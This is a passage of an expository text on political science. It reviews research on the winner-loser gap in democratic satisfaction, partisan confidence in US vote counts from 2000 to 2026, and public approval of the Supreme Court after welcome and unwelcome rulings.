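Daoust, Nemčok, Broniecki and Loewen (2024) questioned whether having one's party in government causes the gap at all. Winners may be more satisfied partly because they support a large party, as the New Zealand study's control for party size suggested. To separate the effects of popularity and power, the researchers looked for elections in which voters knew how many seats each party had won but not which parties would govern.

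Such elections are rare. The researchers went through 389 surveys from 57 countries and dropped those without interviews on both sides of the announcement. They also dropped elections in which one party won a majority or the previous government simply continued. That left the Norwegian, Dutch and Icelandic elections in which, as they report in *Reassessing the winner-loser gap in satisfaction with democracy*, the effect of learning who would govern was indistinguishable from zero. Losers' satisfaction didn't change. The main estimate for winners was a fall of 0.32 standard deviations, which is the wrong direction. (The 95% confidence interval only just excluded zero, at −0.61 to −0.02.)

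The researchers checked whether the news had leaked before the announcement or had taken a few days to reach everybody. They repeated the analysis with false announcement dates, using each of the 30 days before the real date and the 30 days after it. Only three of these 120 estimates, 60 for winners and 60 for losers, were significant in the expected direction, about as many as chance alone would produce.

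The result may be due to low stakes in countries used to coalitions. But New Zealand also has proportional representation, and National's voters became clearly less satisfied there. The gaps also weren't always small. In interviews after the announcement, Norway had no significant gap, but the Dutch gap was about 0.2 standard deviations and the Icelandic one was more than 0.5. Iceland's losers were much less satisfied than its winners, although the announcement itself doesn't seem to have made them so.

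The researchers may have looked too soon, because their method measures only a sudden change at the moment of the announcement. They could also have missed a drop among losers as large as the entire Dutch gap, because the stricter of their methods could reliably detect only effects of around half a standard deviation or more.

The gap may also partly reflect lasting differences between voters, as in the invented Country B. Loveless (2020) used the timing of European Social Survey interviews to follow satisfaction after elections and found that it was quite durable among both winners and losers. He suggests that voting for a winning or losing party may be a small part of some larger link between elections and satisfaction.

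Lasting differences can't be the whole explanation, though. *Going back to the well* (van der Meer and Steenvoorden, 2018) uses four waves of interviews with the same Dutch voters. Elections temporarily raised political support overall and also opened a gap between voters whose parties had gained votes and voters whose parties had not. The study defined winners by their parties' gains, not by whether those parties governed. The Netherlands is also one of the three countries where the announcement of a government had no effect, so popularity may matter more than power there, at least in the short run.

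The 2024 result is best read as evidence against a large, immediate effect in countries used to coalitions. It provides little evidence about what happens two months later, or about voters who care far more than average about who wins.

### Polarized and populist voters react most

An average effect near zero can hide a strong reaction in part of the electorate. Janssen's *Losing the vote, losing the faith* looked for such a group in Britain, using panels from the 2015 and 2019 general elections. The Conservatives won a majority both times, so their voters counted as winners and everyone else as losers. As expected, winners became more satisfied with democracy after the 2015 election and losers less so. Satisfaction fell significantly among polarized losers and rose steeply among polarized winners, and both effects were much stronger in 2019.

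She measured both affective polarization and perceived ideological polarization, which is how far apart people think the parties' policies are. If hurt feelings or motivated reasoning drive the gap, affective polarization should matter more. If expectations about policy drive it, perceived ideological polarization should matter more, since a voter who sees little difference between the parties has little to lose. Both widened the gap, roughly as expected if several of the explanations are true or if the two kinds of polarization tend to occur in the same people.

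Janssen thinks the stronger effects in 2019 suggest that polarization is becoming more important. But the stakes that year were also unusually high, because the election decided whether Britain would leave the European Union on the government's terms. Her results compare individuals, so they don't conflict with those of Dawson, who did not find that the gap reliably widened as whole countries became more polarized.

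Populist voters also react strongly to losing. Populism in this research is the belief that ordinary people share a single will and that a corrupt elite keeps them from getting their way. Schäfer and Wenker (2025) argue in *Losers' Dissent* that people with this view have trouble believing their side lost fairly. To them, if the people are united and the party that speaks for them loses, something must have gone wrong with the election. Their beliefs therefore give them a reason to blame the procedure that other losers don't already have.

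Schäfer and Wenker first compared voters in 39 countries and found that losing lowered satisfaction nearly three times as much among the most populist people as among the least. That comparison can't rule out that dissatisfaction makes people populist, so they turned to panels that surveyed the same people before and after an election. Their German panel recorded satisfaction in the August before the 2017 and 2021 elections and again after a government had formed, which took until March 2018 in the first case. With earlier satisfaction held constant, the least populist losers were no less satisfied than comparable winners, while the most populist losers were about 12 points less satisfied on a scale from 0 to 100.

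A Dutch panel covering the 2010, 2012 and 2017 elections showed the same pattern, although it had no questions about populist attitudes, so Schäfer and Wenker had to rely on expert ratings of the parties people voted for. Winning or losing made no difference to the satisfaction of people who voted for non-populist parties. That may help explain why the 2012 announcement had no visible effect in the Netherlands, if most Dutch voters don't react much to who governs.

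The German result depends heavily on voters for the radical right Alternative for Germany (AfD). When Schäfer and Wenker excluded them, the difference between more and less populist people was no longer significant. The AfD was in opposition after both elections, so the panel shows how its voters respond to defeat but not whether they would be pleased with democracy if they won. The Dutch case is slightly more informative, because the populist Party for Freedom supported a minority government from 2010 to 2012 and then returned to full opposition. Schäfer and Wenker know of no suitable panel that covers a populist party leading a government and then losing, as could happen in a country like Hungary or Poland.

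In Austria's 2024 election, a populist party won the most votes but ended up outside the government, so its voters were in a similar position to National's voters in New Zealand. Partheymüller and Kritzinger (2026), in *When Populists Win but Are Excluded From Power*, argue that in such cases satisfaction changes twice, after the vote and again after the coalition talks.

It is still unclear why populist and polarized voters react so strongly to losing, because explanations based on policy, motivated reasoning and leaders' statements all predict that they would react most. These voters often want policies that are far from the government's, they have strong opinions to defend, and they follow leaders who are quick to question a defeat.

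### If losers are responding to the stakes

Mood has the weakest support of the four explanations, at least as a spillover from feeling bad in general. Expected policy has better support, though it is mostly indirect. Schäfer and Wenker's review of earlier research includes several findings that fit it. Losing had an especially strong effect in the 2016 Brexit referendum, where voters were deciding something large and hard to reverse. The effect was also larger in countries with high inequality, where governments' decisions about taxes and benefits may matter more to people. It was smaller among people who had won an earlier election, who perhaps had more reason to expect to win again.

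If expected policy is the main cause, the gap is partly a reasoned response to the stakes. Someone who relies on a benefit that the new government has promised to abolish has a good reason to be less satisfied with how democracy is working for them. Governments could then narrow the gap by giving losers less to fear, for example by sharing power or making it easier for the next government to undo a decision. This would achieve much more than improving people's mood. Singh similarly advises leaders to calm the rhetoric and concentrate on policy, and he thinks losers are more likely to keep their confidence in democracy if they can still see some of their interests reflected in what the government does.

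But high stakes can also distort people's judgment. The more a voter stands to lose, the more tempting it is to believe that the winners cheated, and the more attention the voter may pay to a leader who claims that they did. A bad policy is a reason to be dissatisfied with a government, and perhaps with the system that elected it, but it isn't evidence that officials miscounted the votes. Losers who begin to doubt the count without any new evidence about it are no longer just responding to the stakes. Questions about the accuracy of the vote are therefore a better way to detect motivated reasoning than questions about satisfaction with democracy, which losers can answer negatively for good reasons.

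## Confidence in American vote counts before and after elections, 2000 to 2026

Americans' confidence in a vote count depends partly on whether their party wins. If it depended only on how well officials did the counting, Democrats and Republicans would report similar confidence, and it would change little once the networks announced a winner. Pollsters have asked about this confidence since the 2000 presidential election, which was decided by a disputed count in Florida. Each party has since won and lost often enough for the polls to show how much confidence depends on the result.

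### Winners gain more than losers lose

*Partisanship and Voter Confidence, 2000–2012* (Sances and Stewart, 2014) combines about 30 national surveys from those years. Some asked voters whether their own vote was counted correctly, and others asked about votes across the country. The paper counts people as confident only if they chose the most confident answer available, usually "very confident". Most later polls also count people who are "somewhat" confident, so their percentages are much higher.

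The winner effect is the winners' change in confidence minus the losers' change, which removes any shift common to both groups, such as one caused by a smoothly run election. Winners' confidence in the count of their own ballots rose by about 20 percentage points and losers' fell by about 2, an effect of 22 points. For the national count, the effect was 32 points. The standard errors were 8 and 9 points respectively, so the effect is clearly present but its size is uncertain.

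Almost all of the effect on the first question came from winners. Losing an election did not convince many people that officials had miscounted their own vote.

These surveys interviewed different people before and after each election, up to a year on either side, and much else can change in that time. Sances and Stewart therefore also used three panels, which interviewed the same people before and after an election. In 2008 the winner effect was 15 points for confidence in one's own ballot and 47 points for confidence in the national count. In 2012 it was 11 and 15 points. In 2004 there was no winner effect on confidence in one's own ballot. About 85% of the winning Republicans had already been very confident, so their confidence had little room to rise.

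They also used a 2012 survey of 200 voters in every state to test whether voters were reacting to a particular result or to a general sense of having won. States where Barack Obama won just over half the vote should be much like states where he won just under half, except in which side won. At the 50% line, the gap between the two parties' confidence in the state's count jumped by 28 points. The gap for one's own vote jumped by 13 points, and the gap for the national count did not jump. A general sense of having won would presumably have widened all three gaps, so voters seem to have judged each count by its own result.

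For much of the 2000s, Democrats were 20 to 50 points less confident in vote counts than Republicans. The gap shrank after Democratic victories in 2006 and 2008, and after Obama's re-election in 2012, Democrats were about 20 points more confident than Republicans. Controlling for trust in government hardly changed these figures.

Charles Stewart later extended the series in *Voter Confidence in the 2018 Election*, published by Election Updates. A month before the 2014 election, the two parties were equally confident that their own votes would be counted correctly. After Republicans did well, their confidence rose by 14 points and Democrats' fell slightly. In 2016, Democrats were 15 points more confident than Republicans before the election and 13 points less confident after it, a swing of 28 points in about a month. Sinclair and colleagues' panel that year, described earlier, found the same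 reversal among people interviewed twice.

### The exception of 2018

Winning parties' voters had usually become more confident in the vote count, but Democrats did not when their party won back the House of Representatives in 2018. Stewart polled 1,000 adults in early October and another 1,000 from 7 to 9 November. After the election, 84% of voters were confident in the count of their own ballot, almost the same share as before. Republicans remained more confident than Democrats in the national count.

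Stewart suggested that Democrats might have begun to judge elections by long-standing complaints, such as barriers to voting in some states, which one good result would not resolve. He also conceded that the poll may have been taken too early, when many close races were still undecided and late-counted ballots in western states had yet to show how well Democrats had done.

The result was also mixed. The party outside the White House won the House but not the Senate in 2018, and again in 2022 (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green 2026, *In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory*). Confidence did not change sharply after election day in 2022 either, according to the review of earlier findings in *Contingent Confidence* (Clinton 2025). When each party has won something, it is less obvious who the winners are. An exception is 2010, when Republicans won only the House but Sances and Stewart still found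 that the parties' confidence had shifted since 2008.

### Confidence before anyone has voted

The winner effect is a change in confidence after a result, but the parties often disagree about the count before anyone has voted. In four election years, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans how confident they are that officials will run the coming election fairly and accurately. The table shows the percentages who were very or somewhat confident, from Pew's *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections’ fairness and accuracy?* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

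| Survey | President | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Trump | 75 | 46 | −29 |
| August 2022 | Biden | 46 | 81 | +35 |
| July 2024 | Biden | 47 | 77 | +30 |
| July 2026 | Trump | 55 | 58 | +3 |

In the first three surveys, supporters of the president's party were about 30 points more confident. They may still have trusted the system that gave them victory in the last presidential election, or they may have expected to win the next one.

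The 2016 election can't separate these reasons, because Democrats held the presidency and most forecasts favored Hillary Clinton. July 2024 is more useful because Joe Biden trailed in most national polls that month, yet Democrats were still far more confident in the vote count than Republicans. So the last result, or having one's own party in charge of the federal government, seems to matter more than the expected result.

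In 2026 Republicans held the presidency, but Democrats were the favourites for the midterms. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 43% of Americans expected Democrats to win the most votes and 27% expected Republicans to. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democratic candidates led by eight points among registered voters by early October. The partisan gap in confidence was only three points in July, as one would expect if the effects of past and expected victories roughly cancelled out.

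I would not rely heavily on that reading, because 2018 had the same combination and Republicans were clearly more confident in the national count that autumn. The parties' overall confidence was similar in 2026, but for different reasons, and they disagreed widely about what might go wrong. In the July survey, 83% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats were confident that every citizen who wanted to vote could do so. In April, 79% of Democrats and only 37% of Republicans had thought that "no ineligible voters are permitted to vote" described American elections well.

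### One night in November 2024

The clearest evidence of a result changing people's minds comes from the 2024 presidential election. Joshua Clinton, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, arranged about 48,000 interviews between mid-October and mid-December, with roughly 2,000 a day around the election. Respondents rated how likely it was that officials across the country had counted the votes accurately, and Clinton classed those who answered "extremely" or "very" likely as confident.

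When the networks projected that Donald Trump had won, the share of Republicans confident in the count immediately rose 31 points, from about a quarter to more than half, while the share of Democrats fell 12 points. By mid-December, confidence in the two parties was statistically indistinguishable, and almost 40% of each still lacked confidence in the count.

The overnight jump is unusual, since a new gap in satisfaction took weeks to form in the European elections Bäckström studied. Clinton argues that leaders' messages usually change opinions gradually, so a jump this fast suggests that the result itself caused it. But he acknowledges that he cannot separate the effect of the result from the effect of what politicians said about it that night, because Trump's allies had less to complain about and Kamala Harris promptly conceded.

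The unequal size of the two changes is informative. Suppose that a voter's confidence depended only on the chance that their side would win:

*confidence = a + k × (chance that own side wins)*

In an even race, each side's chance of winning starts at ½, then becomes 1 for the winners and 0 for the losers, so winners' confidence should rise by *k*/2 and losers' should fall by *k*/2. The 31-point rise among Republicans would therefore imply a 31-point fall among Democrats, but the actual fall was 12 points. Expected and actual outcomes can't be the whole explanation.

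About half as many Republicans expressed confidence in the result after losing the 2020 presidential election as Democrats did after losing in 2024. Leaders are a likely reason for the difference. Trump insisted that he had won in 2020, while Democratic politicians vouched for the 2024 count before, during and after the election. This compares different parties in different years, so it doesn't prove that leaders caused the difference.

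Clinton also interviewed the same 6,000 registered voters in October and December. Among Republicans, 37.5% became confident and about 4% stopped being confident. Among Democrats, 17.5% stopped being confident and about 9% became confident. The winner effect was large even though most voters in both parties, 58% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats, did not switch between confident and not confident.

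Those who changed tended to be the most affectively polarized, which Clinton takes as a sign of motivated reasoning. The estimated effect was modest, about five or six points per standard deviation of polarization, and much smaller than the overall rise in confidence among Republicans.

### A year later, winners had lost confidence too

If confidence simply followed victory, Republicans should have stayed confident while Trump was in office. Kousser, Prather and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in American Elections Has Declined Since 2024*, followed the national count through three rounds of surveys run from the University of California San Diego. The last had 11,406 respondents and ended in January 2026. These are the percentages who were very or somewhat confident:

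| | Before the 2024 election | Just after | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Republicans | 54 | 82 | 65 |
| Democrats | 89 | 77 | 64 |

Confidence in the vote count rose 28 points among Republicans when they won the election and fell 12 points among Democrats. It then fell in both parties, by 17 points among Republicans within a year and by another 13 points among Democrats.

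Part of the later fall in confidence may come from a change in the question. Just after the election, people were judging a count that had already happened. A year later, they were predicting how officials would count the midterm votes, and it's easier to imagine a future election going wrong. But people were also asked for a prediction before the 2024 election, and Democrats were 25 points more confident then than they were about the midterms.

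During 2025 several states redrew their congressional districts to favour the party in control, which gave voters in both parties a new complaint. Only 27% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans had some or a lot of trust that district lines fairly reflect what voters want. Among Democrats, 62% agreed that Republican redistricting was an attempt to rig the midterms, and 47% of Republicans thought the same of Democratic redistricting. About a quarter of each party agreed about their own side. People who think politicians have rigged the map may trust the count less, even though redistricting doesn't affect whether officials count ballots correctly.

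### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and the winner effect returned. The best evidence is the *Survey* published a month later by the States United Democracy Center, which supports state election officials. The center and the polling company YouGov interviewed the same 1,222 Americans in the last week of October and again between 7 and 16 November.

The share of Democrats who were completely or fairly confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%. Independents' confidence hardly changed. Among Republicans, the share who were only slightly confident or not confident at all rose from 34% to 39%.

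The 17-point and 5-point changes can't be added to get a winner effect of 22 points because they count different answers. The Democratic figure counts people near the top of the scale and the Republican figure counts people near the bottom, so the Republican figure would miss someone who moved from "completely confident" to the middle. The panel of 1,222 also has only a few hundred Republicans, so chance could explain a good part of their five-point change. The evidence for the Democrats' rise is much stronger. As in the surveys from 2000 to 2012, confidence changed more among winners than among losers.

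The increase also varied by which vote count people were asked about. Confidence that their own vote was counted accurately rose 6 points, from 74% to 80%. Confidence in the count rose 4 points for their community, 3 points for their state, and 8 points for the nation.

Pew polled 7,692 people who had voted, between 9 and 15 November. Van Green (2026), in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, reported that nearly all Democratic voters and 81% of Republican voters were confident in the count of their own ballot. The gap was much wider on other questions, as the fuller figures in *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026) make clear. Subtracting the Republican percentage from the Democratic one gives:

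| What voters were asked to judge | Democratic House voters | Republican House voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The count of their own vote | 98 | 81 | 17 |
| The national count of polling-place ballots | 97 | 76 | 21 |
| How well officials ran the elections nationally | 97 | 63 | 34 |
| The national count of mail ballots | 94 | 44 | 50 |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans ranged from 17 to 50 points depending on the question, even though the same voters answered every question in the same week about the same election. Democrats were almost unanimous on every question, so nearly all of the variation came from Republicans.

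Sances and Stewart suggest that such differences arise because people rely more on their party when they know less about what they are judging. Voters fill in their own ballot and may know the volunteers who take it, but they can't watch a warehouse of envelopes in another state. Most voters have seen neither the distant polling places nor the distant mail counts, though, so this doesn't explain why Republicans trusted the polling places so much more. Something else must have lowered their trust in mail ballots, and Trump's long campaign against them is the obvious candidate.

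Survey answers also depend on the wording of the question. Parks (2026), in *Trump initially accepted the midterm results*, reported polling in which fewer than half of Republicans called the midterms "free and fair", although 63% told Pew that officials had run them at least somewhat well. A person might deny that an election was "free and fair" because of district maps, ineligible voters or news coverage, without doubting the work of election officials.

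### Republicans gave the same answers in 2022

Republican voters were about as confident in vote counts after the 2022 midterms, when their party won the House, as they were in 2026, which suggests that losing did not cause their doubts in 2026. After the midterms, 41% were confident in the mail count, compared with 44% in 2026. For ballots cast at polling places, the figures were 75% in 2022, according to Pew results quoted in Political Wire's *Most Voters Are Confident Their Votes Were Counted* (2022), and 76% in 2026. Democratic voters' confidence in polling-place ballots was 97% in both years, although their party lost the House in 2022.

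Losing therefore cannot be the whole cause of the 50-point gap over mail ballots. Republicans' confidence may not have risen much in 2022 because Democrats kept the Senate and Republicans didn't feel like winners, but that doesn't explain why their confidence didn't fall further in 2026, when they clearly lost.

Pew's survey from just before the 2026 election helps to date the gap. In early October, 64% of Democratic voters and 42% of Republican voters were confident that officials would count mail ballots as voters intended, according to San Bernardino American News' *Public Confidence in U.S. Elections* (2026), which reprinted Pew's announcement. The gap then was 64 − 42 = 22 points, and in November it was 94 − 44 = 50. The election therefore came with a widening of 28 points, and all of it was on the Democratic side, where confidence went up by 30 points. Republicans moved up by 2. (The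 October respondents were registered voters who backed a candidate and the November respondents had actually voted, so the comparison is approximate.)

The mail gap in November reflects steady distrust among Republicans and changing confidence among Democrats. Republicans' distrust was about the same before the election, after it, and four years earlier. Democrats' confidence was 88% in the 2022 midterms and 85% among Harris voters in 2024, dropped to 64% when Trump was back in office, and rose again after Democrats won.

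### What a result tells voters about the count

Democrats' 30-point rise looks like people trusting a procedure because they liked its result, but it could also be reasonable. People who feared that the other side would rig an election, and then saw their own side win, have some evidence that it wasn't rigged.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that would be reasonable. For a voter who suspects that the count might be rigged against their party:

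*P(rigged | result) = P(rigged) × P(result | rigged) ÷ P(result)*

In a hypothetical midterm, Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if the count is honest. A Democratic voter believes there is a 20% chance that Republicans have rigged the count, which would cut the Democrats' chance of winning to 20%. The voter therefore puts the overall chance of a Democratic win at 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. After Democrats win, the voter's estimate of the chance that the count was rigged falls from 20% to 0.04 ÷ 0.68, or about 6%.

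A Republican believes there is a 20% chance that Democrats have rigged the election, which would guarantee them a win, and an 80% chance that they would win an honest one. This voter's overall chance of a Democratic win is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. After the Republican candidate loses, the voter's estimate of the chance of rigging rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.84, or about 24%. It rises by only about four points because the voter already expected Democrats to win an honest election.

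Although both voters started with the same suspicion and reasoned correctly, a winner-loser gap of 18 points opened between them. Winners accounted for most of the gap, as they did for most of the real change in 2026. The same reasoning can produce the unequal changes of 2024 if Democrats started with little suspicion and Republicans with a lot. A Democrat who saw a 5% chance of rigging before an even race, and thought a rigged count would certainly defeat Harris, should have raised that estimate to just under 10% after she lost.

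This example doesn't show that American voters reason this way, because the figures are invented and motivated reasoning predicts changes in the same directions. It does show that a change in confidence after an election isn't enough to prove bias, even on a question with a correct answer. Suspicion that doesn't respond to results or other evidence would be a sign of bias, and Republicans' view of the mail count comes closer to that than the winner effect does.

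Some of the initial suspicion may have been a response to real events. On 15 October 2026 the Justice Department sued California to stop it from counting ballots it had mailed to people the Trump administration alleged were noncitizens. Pew had finished its survey by then, so the lawsuit can't account for Democrats' 64%, but it shows that worries about federal interference in mail voting had some basis. *UCSD survey finds fewer than half of Americans trust US elections* (Gotta, September 2026) listed redistricting, the threat of immigration officers at polling places and Trump's repeated claims of fraud among the main sources of distrust.

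### Fraud claims

Trump's supporters could have become suspicious of mail ballots for their own reasons and then welcomed his claims. To test whether the claims themselves reduce confidence, researchers have to control who hears them.

*The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey experiment run after the 2018 midterms, when prominent Republicans had made unsubstantiated fraud claims about close races. The experiment randomly assigned people to read unfounded allegations of fraud, allegations followed by a correction, or neither. Reading the allegations lowered confidence in elections, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump, but did not lower support for democracy in general. The corrections did not measurably restore confidence.

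The experiment assigned the messages at random, so the difference in confidence can't come from already suspicious people seeking out the claims. Differing election results can't explain it either, since everyone had lived through the same midterms. This is good evidence that leaders can create distrust without a defeat. However, the experiment measured only the immediate effect of a few messages, while voters hear the same claims for years.

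A poll described in PBS News' *How Trump's mail voting claims are affecting voters* (2026) found that Trump's claims about mail ballots persuaded his loyal coalition and almost nobody else. Most Republicans doubted that the 2026 midterms were fair even though Trump initially accepted the results, so a leader's past claims may keep influencing supporters after the leader's position changes.

Some of these doubts may not be sincere. A Republican who tells a pollster that officials miscounted the votes may only be expressing dislike of Democrats, and a Democrat who praises the count may only be celebrating. Political scientists call this expressive responding, and if it were common, much of the gap would reflect partisan feeling rather than beliefs about the count.

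Graham and Yair (2023), in *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, used several techniques meant to discourage people from answering just to support their party. If Republicans had been claiming fraud only out of party loyalty, fewer should have done so under those conditions. The techniques made little difference, so most of the Republicans who said the 2020 election was stolen apparently believed it.

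That result concerns one claim and one party. It doesn't show that winners are equally sincere, and some of the 31-point Republican jump in 2024 could still be celebration. Clinton thinks the distinction between sincere belief and cheering may matter less than it seems, because the stability of a democracy depends on how much confidence voters have, whatever its source. I think this is only half right, because the source matters a good deal to anyone trying to raise confidence. Evidence about the count can persuade a sincere doubter but not someone who is only cheering.

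### Whether better-run elections help

After the disputed 2000 presidential election in Florida, Congress tried to restore confidence by passing the Help America Vote Act, which paid for new voting machines. Many counties switched from paper ballots to electronic machines, and some later switched back.

Sances and Stewart found that in 2008, voters in counties that had switched from electronic machines to paper were 12 points less likely to be very confident in their own vote than voters in counties that had used paper throughout. Voters in counties that had switched from paper to electronic machines were 4 points less likely. Confidence in counties that had used electronic machines throughout was about the same as in the paper-only counties. By 2012 none of these differences was statistically significant. Switching seems to have lowered confidence for a while, whichever system a county moved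 to.

Counties that replace their machines may have had trouble with them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of new equipment. But it suggests that replacing equipment is an unreliable way to gain trust, and Sances and Stewart expected the same of new identification rules. Whether such rules build trust also matters in law, because in 2008 the Supreme Court partly justified Indiana's photo identification requirement by the state's interest in assuring the public that elections were honest. If a reform takes effect just before a party wins, that party's supporters will become more confident even if the reform did nothing. Sances and Stewart warn that election results affect confidence enough to make a harmful reform look helpful.

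Audits come closer to addressing the doubt itself. After an election, officials check a sample of paper ballots against the machine count. In *Trust in the Count*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2024) found through survey experiments that people's responses to an audit depended more on who conducted it and how they announced the findings than on the size of the error. Voters apparently want to know whom they are trusting, much as they do with fraud claims. A losing side that distrusts election officials may therefore distrust their audit too, which would limit audits as a remedy.

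Running elections may make people's confidence in the count depend less on who wins, and Clinton's 2024 survey of about 1,400 local politicians and officials gives this idea some support. Confidence among the Republicans surveyed doubled after Trump won, much as it did among Republican voters. But the Republicans who ran elections were almost 30 points more confident than other local Republican politicians before the election, and still 20 points more confident after it. Clinton points out that they may have chosen the job because they already trusted elections.

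Most voters see only their own part of an election firsthand, and that usually goes well. In Pew's November 2026 survey, 79% of voters found voting very easy, and only 4% of those who voted in person waited more than half an hour. People who voted by mail were about as confident in the count of their own ballot as people who voted in person (91% and 90%), but confidence in the nationwide mail count differed by 50 points between the parties. A good experience with a voting method therefore doesn't seem to make voters trust it when other people use it. *Will votes be counted accurately?* (Bowman 2026) describes the same difference over two decades of Pew surveys, in which about 90% of voters were confident in the count of their own vote and about 80% in the count of everyone else's.

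## Trust in courts after welcome and unwelcome rulings

Election officials only count votes, so people who doubt them are doubting their honesty or competence. Judges have to choose the winner, and almost every choice disappoints somebody. US Supreme Court justices serve for life and often rule on questions that divide the country, and voters can't remove them for a bad ruling. The Court works only if people who dislike a ruling still accept that it was the right body to make it. This makes courts a hard test of whether trust can survive an unwelcome outcome. But judges are supposed to be impartial and they publish their reasons, so courts should be among the institutions best able to keep the trust of people they rule against.

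The justices also need public trust for practical reasons. Alexander Hamilton called the judiciary the least dangerous branch of government because it relies on Congress for money and on the president to enforce its rulings. Dodson (2025) argues in *The Supreme Court and Public Opinion* that the court therefore has to cultivate the public's affection to stay independent of the politicians whose help it needs.

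### Gallup's record since 2000

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since 2000 whether they approve of the way the Supreme Court is handling its job. The question is about current performance, so it measures specific support fairly directly. Approval was 62% in the first poll and 33% in July 2026, the lowest on record, according to Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026). The gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval averaged 18 points from 2000 to 2010 and has averaged 32 points since.

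Republicans' approval of the Supreme Court has risen and fallen sharply. In January 2001, a few weeks after the court settled the disputed presidential election in favour of George W. Bush, 80% of them approved. In 2015, after the justices legalised same-sex marriage nationwide and upheld a major part of Barack Obama's health care law, 18% did. Republican presidents had appointed five of the nine justices at the time, so Republicans were apparently reacting to the decisions rather than to who had appointed the justices. Their approval has mostly been above 60% since 2017, when Donald Trump appointed the first of his three justices, and was 79% in September 2025.

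Gallup also asks how much trust and confidence people have in the judicial branch as a whole, "headed by the Supreme Court". Gallup's *New High Say Supreme Court Is Too Conservative* reported that 81% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats had at least a fair amount in September 2025, the widest gap Gallup had found on this question. Democrats were once the more trusting party, with 87% in 2009. Republicans were at 86% in 2008.

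Obama replaced Bush as president between those two polls, which is probably not a coincidence. Jones and Hogenboom-Jones point out in *Record Party Gaps in Job Approval of Supreme Court, Congress* that supporters of the president's party have usually given the court higher ratings: Republicans from 2001 to 2008, Democrats from 2009 to 2016, and Republicans again from 2017 to 2020. A new president doesn't change who the justices are, so some of the gap must come from how people feel about the federal government in general. Confidence in vote counts follows the president's party in much the same way.

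The pattern broke under Joe Biden. In his first year the parties' ratings of the court were fairly close. In June 2022 *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* ended the constitutional right to abortion that the court had recognised in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. Republicans' approval of the court rose sharply and Democrats' fell sharply, although the president was a Democrat. Opinions of Congress are more predictable because they reverse whenever control changes. Republicans' approval of Congress went from 8% in February 2021 to 61% in July 2025, while Democrats' went from 61% to 6%. Opinions of the court now depend less on who is president and more on what people think its majority is doing.

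### The fall in Republican approval in 2026

Between September 2025 and July 2026, Republicans' approval of the court fell from 79% to 58%. This is a rough natural experiment on how favorable rulings affect approval. The same justices were following the same procedures, but they had ruled against the president on some of the issues he cared about most. They rejected his legal basis for imposing tariffs without Congress, struck down his order limiting birthright citizenship, stopped him from immediately removing a member of the Federal Reserve Board, and let states keep counting mail ballots that arrive after election day.

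Republicans had little reason to change their minds if they were judging only how the court works. Democrats went from 14% to 12%, so a problem that bothered everybody is unlikely to explain the fall.

This is only a rough experiment, though, because Republicans had also won cases. The court expanded the president's power to fire members of independent agencies and upheld state laws restricting transgender athletes in women's sports. Gallup suggests that the defeats mattered more to Republicans than the victories.

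The size of the fall is also uncertain. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults, with a margin of error of four points. If about 350 of them were Republicans, the margin for Republicans alone would be around seven points. Marquette Law School, which polls on the court every couple of months, found a smaller decline. These are the percentages who approved, from Conway (2026), in *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines*:

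| Survey | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 81 | 19 |
| November 2025 | 74 | 17 |
| January 2026 | 78 | 17 |
| April 2026, after the tariff ruling | 70 | 19 |
| May 2026 | 76 | 20 |
| July 2026, after the birthright ruling | 74 | 22 |
| September 2026 | 71 | 19 |

Republicans' approval fell by ten points over the year, about half as much as in Gallup's polls. It was lowest in April, in the first survey after the February tariff ruling, but had nearly recovered by May, and it changed little after the birthright ruling at the end of June. Some of the decline came before either ruling. Each survey included only about a thousand adults, so differences of a few points between surveys may be noise. Republicans clearly became less satisfied with the court that year, but the timing doesn't firmly link the change to the two rulings.

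Trump's reaction is another possible cause. He criticised the unfavourable rulings when they came out, and in September he complained that the justices were "not the people I interviewed" (Lotz, 2026, *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS*). Experiments show that politicians' fraud claims can lower their supporters' confidence in elections, and attacks on judges could work the same way. Republicans who heard about the tariff ruling mostly heard the president's opinion of it too, so polls can't separate the effects of the two.

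Many Republicans also underestimated how often the court sided with Trump. In July 2026, 63% of Republicans thought it had rarely or never sided with his administration during his second term, which The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington state, called inaccurate. They seem to have been responding to a few famous defeats. General discontent with government may also have contributed. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) found that trust in all three branches was at a record low that autumn.

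### Why Democrats' approval did not rise

Democrats' support for the court was about the same in 2026 as a year earlier, at 12% in Gallup's July poll and 19% in Marquette's September poll, even though Trump had lost the tariff and birthright cases, as they wanted. After American elections, by contrast, winners' confidence in the vote count usually rises by more than losers' confidence falls.

One explanation is that Democrats didn't feel like winners. The court had also let Trump tighten asylum rules, end protected status for some immigrants and fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. In Marquette's May survey, 79% of Democrats thought the court ruled for his administration often or fairly often. In September, after Trump's big defeats that term, 75% still did.

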